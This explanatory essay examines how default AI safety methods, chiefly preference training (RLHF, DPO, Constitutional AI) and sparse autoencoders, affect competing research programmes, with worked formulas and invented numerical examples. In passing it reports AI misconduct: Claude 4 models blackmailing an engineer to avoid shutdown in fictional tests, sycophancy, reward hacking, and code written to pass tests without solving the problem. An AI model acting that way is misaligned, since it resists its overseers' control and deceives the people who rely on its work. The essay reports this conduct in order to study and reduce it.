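# How a Standard AI Safety Method Affects the Research Programmes That Compete with It

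## What does it mean for a default method to crowd out its rivals?

AI safety research is technical work aimed at keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Researchers pursue dozens of methods, and occasionally one becomes a default method, which researchers, companies and reviewers assume will be used unless someone argues for another. Training language models on human judgments of their answers became a default in the early 2020s. In the smaller field that studies the insides of neural networks, a tool called the sparse autoencoder was the default for a time. The worry is that defaults draw people, money and attention away from alternatives that researchers may badly need later if the default stops working.

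A default method crowds out its rivals if thousands of choices by researchers and grant-makers, each reasonable on its own, leave the smaller programmes with fewer people or less money than they would have had without a default. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue that a small consultancy compiled partly to help newcomers find their way, shows how much programmes differ in size. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, and between one and ten on Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals. These counts are rough, because each entry received only about two hours of work. A newcomer might reasonably join the larger group because it has more colleagues and jobs, or the smaller one because they may add more there.

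### The methods in competition

A research programme is a line of work that several people pursue over years, with shared assumptions, methods and problems. Five programmes matter most here.

Preference training means training a model on judgments of which of its answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the judgments come from people. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, say RLHF is "a default ingredient" of current language models because developers can add it to other kinds of training at moderate cost and it turns an erratic text predictor into something that follows instructions. Companies would therefore want it even if they had no interest in safety.

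The method depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike observed that developers can pay people for their judgments for now, but that the tasks will eventually become too hard for that. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. It was already one of the five problems in the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes that agenda as turning philosophical worries into technical ones. In debate, one method of scalable oversight, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Its proponents are betting that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In iterated amplification,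 a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, and developers then train a model to reproduce the combined result.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Some train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features, which they hope are meaningful. Others trace circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) or look for the internal direction that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Sparse autoencoders therefore have rivals within mechanistic interpretability as well as outside it.

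Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal agent is, mostly done without reference to current models. Researchers in the field study decision theory, optimisation and abstraction, hoping to find conditions that any safe agent must meet, even one that can rewrite itself.

Some designs are meant to be safe because of how the system is built. In guaranteed-safe AI, a system produces code or a control policy along with a quantitative guarantee that the output meets a formal specification, given a model of the world. Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, still uses neural networks but drops the usual sequence of pretraining on text, fine-tuning on examples and RLHF. Its developers would train a model from scratch to weigh competing explanations of what it observes and to answer questions with stated uncertainty.

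### The safety tax

These programmes differ a good deal in what a company must give up to adopt them. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the money, time or performance lost by making a system safe with a given method. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he worked at OpenAI, divides it into performance taxes (the safer model does something worse), development taxes (researchers' time, computing, pay for human raters) and time-to-deployment taxes (the product ships later). He converts lost performance into computing costs. If the safer model can match the original only by producing two answers and keeping the better one, each answer costs twice as much, and the tax is 100%. He argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily.

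A tax can also be negative. When OpenAI compared InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, with GPT-3, raters on average preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same training had lowered scores on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, though OpenAI mostly reversed this loss by mixing in pretraining data. So a method can lower benchmark scores and still make a model more useful to people. This is a reason to doubt the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which states that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, more carefully recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a loss.

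Dung and Mai note that a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010 would be safe but would still fail, because too many developers would refuse to accept the alignment tax. They judge the tax low for RLHF and high for Scientist AI and iterated amplification. They do not judge it for debate, because they knew of no highly capable general system that used debate. The two broad responses to a high tax are to get developers to accept it, through persuasion or an agreement among them, and to do research that lowers it. EA Forum's *alignment tax* credits this distinction to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF.

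The size of the tax also depends on what developers have already built. The InstructGPT-style training sequence took Leike and his colleagues about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because they could reuse data and code. A rival programme has no such data and code to reuse. Part of its tax may therefore come from the default's head start, so a high tax is weak evidence that the rival is inherently worse.

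### Five ways for a rival to lose ground

People who say that a default has pushed out its rivals may have any of several events in mind.

In the mildest form of crowding out, a research programme becomes a smaller part of the field because the field grows faster than it does. This can happen even while the programme publishes more every year, hires more people and loses none of its researchers.

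A rival programme's output can also fall in absolute terms. That is a more serious loss, but the default method may not have caused it. A funder may have collapsed, a founder may have retired, or the researchers may have solved their problem.

A safety programme can also be absorbed into ordinary engineering, so that it grows but people no longer count it as safety research. Preference training is the leading example. Absorption makes safety work hard to count because the people who do it have changed labels. Arb Research found that some of Meta's safety work was "integrated into" capabilities research and some was done by a separate alignment team, so an outsider who counts only the separate team will miss the rest. Even a single paper can be hard to classify. The catalogue lists a 2025 paper on debate, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, both under debate and under the broad heading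 that covers preference training, so it can be counted as evidence for the health of either the default or its rival.

A programme's own supporters may abandon it because they no longer think it works. Default methods can lose supporters this way too. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave the method lower priority. It is hard to tell whether researchers left a method because they lost confidence in it or because an alternative was more rewarding. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes three proposals for scalable oversight that were circulating around 2018: Christiano's iterated amplification, Irving's debate and Leike's recursive reward modelling. All three men then did engineering work on RLHF, which according to the essay had little to do with the theoretical merits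 of their proposals. Christiano has since defended his reasons for working on RLHF. The essay is based partly on recollection and was written to hold people to account, so its claims about motives should be treated with some caution. The sequence of events is consistent with the men having changed their minds, having taken a sensible first step towards the harder methods, or having left the methods they had proposed as successors to RLHF because it had become the default.

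A default method crowds out a rival programme when the rival gets fewer resources than it would have had if the method had not become the default. Nobody has observed that alternative, so a fall in the rival's share of the field or in its absolute size does not establish crowding out. A programme that grows every year may still be crowded out if it would otherwise have grown faster.

The comparison also depends on which resources could have gone to a rival. Most of the money behind the 500 or more people who work on adjusting model outputs comes from the AI industry. If companies hired them to improve products, few of those salaries would otherwise have gone to agent foundations. Philanthropic grants and doctoral students could much more plausibly have gone elsewhere. Some losses don't show up in budgets. *What just happened?* argues that Christiano's way of dividing up the field treated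 understanding intelligence as useful mainly for building an AI from scratch, and so left out the possibility that agent foundations could help align ordinary neural networks. If that is right, agent foundations lost potential recruits who never considered it.

### Crowding in and lock-in

A default can also crowd in its rivals, meaning that it brings tools, money or people they can use and leaves them with more than they would have had without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text a model reads about AI shapes its later conduct. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included roughly 1% synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. To find out whether the effect would last, the researchers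 needed to train the models further with a standard sequence, and they took one from an existing open project, including its 270,000 preference pairs. After that training, when prompted to behave well, the model given the synthetic text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The method lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points.

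The default's public data and recipes let Tice and colleagues, a small team, test a different idea with few resources. But the safety examples they borrowed dealt mainly with toxic text and dangerous requests, whereas the team cared about deception and power-seeking. They attribute a slight rise in their altered model's misalignment after the standard training to this mismatch. Crowding in of this kind favours rivals that fit the existing training sequence over programmes such as agent foundations, which has much less use for 270,000 preference pairs.

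Lock-in occurs when a field stays with one method because switching is difficult, whether or not the method is best. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) gives the example of nuclear reactors, where early military demand settled the industry on a light-water design less suited to civilian use. Lock-in differs from crowding out, which is about what the rivals receive. If switching stays easy, a default may take resources from its rivals for a few years and then lose them again. A field may also lock itself into the best method available. Crowding out does no harm where the rival was a poor idea, so whether it happens and whether it does harm need separate arguments.

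### Counts, shares and the effective number of topics

Counts and shares are two measures of how a field divides its effort. A count is the number of papers, researchers or dollars that go to a programme, and a share is that count divided by the total for the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts 72% of 2,182 safety papers in three subdomains. This share alone does not show whether the remaining subdomains were growing or shrinking.

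The effective number of topics sums up the whole distribution in one figure. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ are the shares of k topics, then

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The sum in the brackets is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Economists use it to measure market concentration, and Klinger and colleagues apply it to research topics. It equals the chance that two papers drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same topic. If four topics each have a quarter of the papers, N = 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. When the shares are unequal, N is the number of equal-sized topics that would be just as concentrated.

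Take an invented field with one default and three rivals, five years apart:

| Programme | Papers, start | Share, start | Papers, end | Share, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 40% | 680 | 85% |
| Rival A | 20 | 20% | 40 | 5% |
| Rival B | 20 | 20% | 40 | 5% |
| Rival C | 20 | 20% | 40 | 5% |
| Whole field | 100 | 100% | 800 | 100% |

Each rival has doubled its output of papers but lost three quarters of its share of the total. The sum of squared shares rises from 0.28 to 0.73, so the effective number of topics falls from about 3.6 to 1.4, although none of the four programmes has shrunk.

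Whether the default crowded out Rival A depends on how many papers Rival A would have published without the default, which the table does not show. Suppose the field would have grown to only 300 papers, with Rival A keeping its 20% share. Rival A would then have published 60 papers instead of 40, so the default crowded out 20. Suppose instead that without a commercially useful method the field would have attracted little new money and stopped at 125 papers. Rival A's 20% would then have been 25 papers, so the default crowded in 15.

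The effective number also depends on how the papers are divided into topics. If the default's 680 papers are split into two equal topics, such as two variants of preference training, N rises from 1.4 to 2.7 with no change in the research. Klinger and colleagues distinguish three components of diversity: variety (how many classes there are), balance (how evenly they divide the total) and disparity (how different they are from one another). N measures variety and balance but not disparity, so two variants of RLHF count as being as different from each other as RLHF is from agent foundations. N can be compared between years or studies only when the list of topics stays the same.

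## How did preference training become the standard?

Preference training began in 2017 as a way to teach simulated robots goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Within five years OpenAI was using it on its commercial language models, and most chatbot developers soon did the same. The steps of the procedure largely explain why it spread so fast.

### The procedure

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are common in its training text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later work. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for which contractors had written good answers. It then sampled four to nine answers to each of about 33,000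 prompts and asked contractors to rank them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Applying it to the difference between the two rewards gives the estimated chance that a person would choose the first answer over the second, much as a difference in chess ratings gives the chance of winning a game.

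Suppose someone asks why the moon has phases. A rater prefers answer A, that people on Earth see varying amounts of the moon's sunlit side, to answer B, that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. An untrained reward model might give A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.8. The difference is −0.6, so the estimated chance that a person would choose A is 35%, and the loss is 1.04. After training on many comparisons, the model might give A 1.2 and B 0.2, which raises the estimated chance to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31.

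In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

objective = average of [ r(answer) − β log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ) ]

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it has seen. Without it, the language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

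If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and β is 0.5, the objective works out as follows:

| How often the model gives answer A | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (starting point) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 88% | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The best policy gives the correct answer 88% of the time. Going to 100% would earn more reward, but the extra penalty would outweigh the gain. A smaller β would move the best policy closer to 100%.

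### Two changes to the recipe

This procedure is awkward to run because developers have to train and store several networks and keep sampling new answers during the reinforcement learning, which is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, uses the exact solution to the objective above. For any reward function, the best model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. One can also work backwards from the change in a model's probabilities to the rewards for which that model would be best.

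In the moon example, answer A went from 50% to 88% and answer B from 50% to 12%. The logarithms of those two changes are 0.57 and −1.43. Their difference is 2.0, and multiplying by β gives 1.0, exactly the gap between the rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. The rescaling factor, which would be very expensive to compute for a real model, is the same for both answers and cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put this expression in place of the reward gap in the first formula and train the language model directly on the pairs:

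loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the changes are largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogues, DPO did as well as or better than the usual reinforcement learning. The largest models tested had about 6 billion parameters, so the tests could not show whether the result would hold for the biggest systems.

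The other change was to replace human judgments about harm with those of a language model, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, did in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote around ten principles, had a model use them to criticise and revise its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of new answers against the principles, and the team trained a reward model on its choices. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

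Bai and colleagues wanted to use AI feedback partly because it makes faults easier to correct. In their earlier work, contractors had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Correcting this with human labels means collecting tens of thousands of new ones, whereas with AI feedback developers can rewrite a few sentences of instructions and rerun the comparisons. Contractors preferred the assistant trained with AI feedback to ones that the company had trained on human judgments of harm.

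DPO and AI feedback are both still forms of preference training. DPO changes how developers use a pair of answers in training, while AI feedback has a model, rather than a person, choose the better answer.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worried that a system would maximise the reward its designers wrote down, even where this differed from what the designers wanted. It is hard to write a formula for scrambling an egg, for example, but easy to recognise when someone has done it. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which better matched a short description of the task. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a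 backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

People had trained machines with ratings and rankings before. Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach and stressed its cost from the start. Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, which the team thought made the method cheap enough to use on the most advanced systems of the day.

Over the next few years OpenAI applied the method to language, at first mostly to summaries. In 2022 InstructGPT extended it to nearly anything a customer might ask. In November of that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way on conversations. ChatGPT's success gave every competitor a reason to copy the method, and research papers on RLHF multiplied.

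The full recipe was still difficult for people outside large companies. DPO removed much of that difficulty in 2023, because anyone who could fine-tune a model could now also train it on preferences. Rafailov and colleagues expected users to download existing comparisons instead of paying for new ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method's main attractions are simpler code and more stable training. Open software libraries soon included DPO, and the public training sequence that Tice and colleagues borrowed grew out of this work.

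### Why companies adopted it

Preference training made models better products. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time even when researchers improved GPT-3's prompts with worked examples. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors also preferred a small InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3, and the small model was much cheaper to run.

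The method also suited what customers asked for. About 57% of the requests in OpenAI's sample were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no answer key. Some other developers were fine-tuning models on public collections of language tasks, mostly questions that a computer can mark. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

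Rival safety programmes had nothing like this to offer a product team. Debate and iterated amplification are meant for tasks that people cannot judge unaided, but in 2022 most customers wanted help with tasks they could judge themselves. Agent foundations had no model to improve, and mechanistic interpretability might have explained why a model gave a bad answer but would not have given customers the good answers they were paying for.

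Preference training was also easy to add to what companies already did. They had spent heavily on pretraining, and the new method began where pretraining ended. Dung and Mai observe that AI feedback and interpretability-based methods can also be combined fairly easily with pretraining followed by preference training. In debate and iterated amplification, as originally conceived, a system acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. To try either, a company would have had to reorganise its training, and to try Scientist AI it would have had to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part.

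Pretraining took far more computing than the steps that followed. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a whole day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning the largest model on written answers took 4.9 and the full InstructGPT training took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. These figures leave out the contractors' pay, but the researchers said that data collection also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

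OpenAI's customers also supplied most of the prompts, through a web page where they could try earlier versions of the model. A company with more users could therefore collect more examples of what users wanted, which helped preference training but none of the rival programmes.

Ouyang and colleagues saw easy adoption as part of the safety argument for RLHF, and called their results good news for the method because its alignment tax was low. Whether RLHF research has made AI safer overall is still disputed. InstructGPT shows that the method can bring a commercial benefit without a matching safety benefit, because the model learned to follow instructions, which is most of what paying customers want but only part of what safety researchers want. During training, the researchers put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. The finished model produced less toxic text than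 GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, about as much when the prompt didn't, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text.

### Known limits

A reward model approximates what people want, and a language model can learn to score well on it without doing what they want. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting human feedback throughout training, or the system would exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. With language models, one common result is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong, partly because raters tend to like agreement. *EvalSafetyGap*, which draws on 373 studies, groups sycophancy with reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) as cases where the measure no longer matches the goal. The survey also found that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training set-up,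 which suggests that developers can reduce it and that no single figure describes how bad it is.

Another difficulty is whose preferences the model learns. The judgments used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that changing who is recruited would not be enough to solve the problem. They give a proof that no training procedure can at the same time closely represent a large and varied population, withstand attacks and changed conditions, and need only a manageable amount of computing, and they conclude that present-day RLHF gives up representativeness.

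The paper puts the number of comparisons used in current practice at between 1,000 and 10,000, which is too low. In 2022, OpenAI had 33,000 prompts with at least four ranked answers each, or roughly 200,000 pairs. The paper's theorem also covers any procedure that tries to estimate what a population values, so it is a reason to expect less of alignment training in general but gives little reason to prefer a rival to RLHF.

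The limit that most changed practice appeared when models began to act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced most of this to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the models' safety training was ordinary chat-based RLHF without tool use, which had been enough while people mostly used Claude for conversation. The researchers thought it less likely that some part of training was rewarding the bad behaviour, because misbehaviour continued to fall during further reinforcement learning.

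One of their experiments tested the preference model, Anthropic's name for its reward model. The team generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests and trained Claude on responses in which it behaved well. When another AI model selected the responses, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by the preference model's scores worked even less well. The preference model had served well for chat, but the researchers think that, much like Claude, it was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations.

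### What developers use now

Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A program runs the model's code, or compares its final answer with a known solution, and rewards the model according to the result. This removes the human rater and the learned reward model, so nobody's taste limits the outcome, and a model can in principle become better than the people who set the tasks. The method only works where results can be checked, and a model may still cheat, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Kutasov and colleagues give the growth of this training as a reason to widen safety training too, because as models practise on more kinds of task, developers can no longer assume that lessons from harmless chats will carry over.

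Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that the company intends for Claude, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. In 2022 a constitution was a short list that an AI judge used to compare answers. By 2026 Anthropic was also training models directly on material about its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents discussing the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, then trained a model on them as if they were ordinary text. The rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were written to target blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

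Explaining the reasons for good conduct helped more than only showing it. When the team's examples included Claude's ethical reasoning as well as the right action, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. A set of conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader assessment of Claude's behaviour. The broader assessment matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. The quality of the answers was also important. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

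OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the revision may be a smaller change than the announcement suggests.

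A developer that has specified the behaviour it wants still needs a way to train models to behave that way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and is exploring training methods that would help them adopt the Spec's principles.

### Did anything replace it?

RLHF in its original form is a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. AI judges now make many of the comparisons about harm, automatic checks supply the reward for much of the training in mathematics and programming, and written principles shape the model before reinforcement learning begins. Companies seldom publish how much of a leading model's training still depends on human comparisons, so it is hard to tell from outside.

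Still, developers have mostly added to preference training rather than replaced it. Anthropic was using a preference model for RLHF when it ran the experiments on Claude 4, and Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. Checkable tasks cannot take over the open-ended requests that made preference training valuable, such as requests for a short story or advice, because these have no answer key. Reinforcement learning also still comes after pretraining and fine-tuning.

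The researchers overlap too. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 robot paper, the InstructGPT paper and *Teaching Claude Why*. The new methods came largely from companies that already used preference training, and they suit the same equipment, data and staff. A programme such as Scientist AI has gained little from these changes and now has to compete with a default that uses automatic checks and written principles as well as human preferences.

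## What does the rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders show?

Preference training has stayed a default for years while developers added other methods to it. Sparse autoencoders were prominent in mechanistic interpretability for a shorter time. Anthropic drew attention to them in late 2023, Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority in early 2025, and by late 2026 several researchers were arguing that the field had misjudged the problem autoencoders address.

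### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

Each neuron in a network produces a number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and low for others. An obvious way to study a network is to collect the inputs that activate each neuron and look for a pattern. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked this way in their 2020 Circuits programme, and described the image-recognition network InceptionV1 as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts this work among the foundations of modern mechanistic interpretability.

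Many neurons had no single clear meaning. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in the network's last layer made sense. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated things.

The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. It does so by giving each concept a pattern of activation across several neurons. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Here is an invented case with two neurons and three concepts:

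| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Tax law | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Tennis | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to poetry and tennis, and neuron 2 to tax law and tennis, so neither seems to have a clear meaning on its own. Together, their activations identify the text's subject, provided it has only one. A layer of a real network has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so it can have a very large number of nearly separate patterns.

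If superposition is common, researchers can learn little about how a network works from a list of what activates one neuron, and they need another unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) drew this conclusion in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which brought sparse autoencoders to wide attention.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of feature values, f. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

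f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df

Training adjusts the numbers in W, b and D to make this quantity small:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero when the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the sum of the feature values, so training favours explanations that use few features. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

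For the two neurons above, this encoder works:

- poetry = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- tax law = max(0, −x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
- tennis = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4)

A text about tennis produces activations of 0.6 and 0.8. The formulas give 0 for poetry, 0 for tax law and 1 for tennis. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by its pattern and adds the results, which returns 0.6 and 0.8 exactly.

The penalty matters because a mixture of 0.6 poetry and 0.8 tax law would also rebuild the activations without error. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 for the mixture and 0.10 for the single tennis feature, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the tennis feature.

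The same example shows how the method can fail. A poem about tax law activates both neurons at 1.0. The encoder then gives 0 for poetry, 0 for tax law and 3 for tennis. With only two neurons, it can recover concepts only if they seldom occur together.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without specifying the concepts in advance, then work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. This was a large part of the method's appeal for safety, since a model might have dangerous concepts that nobody had thought to test for.

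### From one layer to commercial models

Anyone choosing a research topic in late 2023 had good reason to avoid studying neurons. Anthropic's 2023 experiment used a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. When a rater scored the original neurons for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

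The companies then scaled the method up. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers on almost any subject. OpenAI followed in June with an autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4. The start-up Goodfire trained one on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes how adjusting features changed the model's answers.

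The field also grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. By then, looking for features had become the normal first step. Anthropic (2025) summed up its team's approach as finding the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact.

Researchers were also finding faults in sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. This last fault makes it harder to argue that the features are the network's real parts. The usual summary scores also often failed to distinguish an autoencoder that had found something a model had learned from one trained on a network with random weights.

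Autoencoders also made some circuits harder to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each of which responds to its inputs in its own way, so a full circuit may be too big to analyse. The paper works with transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Transcoders modify the standard method but keep its central assumption, that researchers must train a second network to understand the first.

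### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, did better and required much less computation. The team deprioritised basic research on autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several.

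The test was demanding for autoencoders because the probe had labelled examples of what it needed to find. An autoencoder could perform worse than the probe here and still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody had labelled. But safety teams often know what they are looking for, and in those cases the result was a strong reason to try a probe first.

Nanda's team then also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and recommend that researchers measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only if these fail.

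*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given in December, drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detected that it was being tested. In that work, simple activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations, was more effective than complex methods.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard will select the wrong research. Interpretability is resource-intensive, and under the pragmatic programme it must compete with methods that need fewer resources because they never look inside the model. The work that survives will be whatever beats those methods on a metric, even if it explains little. This warning about crowding out is fair, because a field that replaces a default method with a default test can narrow itself just as much. But the test did expose a weakness that years of attractive feature descriptions had not.

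### The return to neurons

The superposition hypothesis survived DeepMind's retreat, but in October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, attacked it directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and Olah had misread their most important evidence, a circuit they found in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the car was hidden there for later neurons to recover. When Cammarata looked again, he found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they had shown, and he knows of no other.

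He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones, different neurons responded to different kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to both cars and unrelated things.

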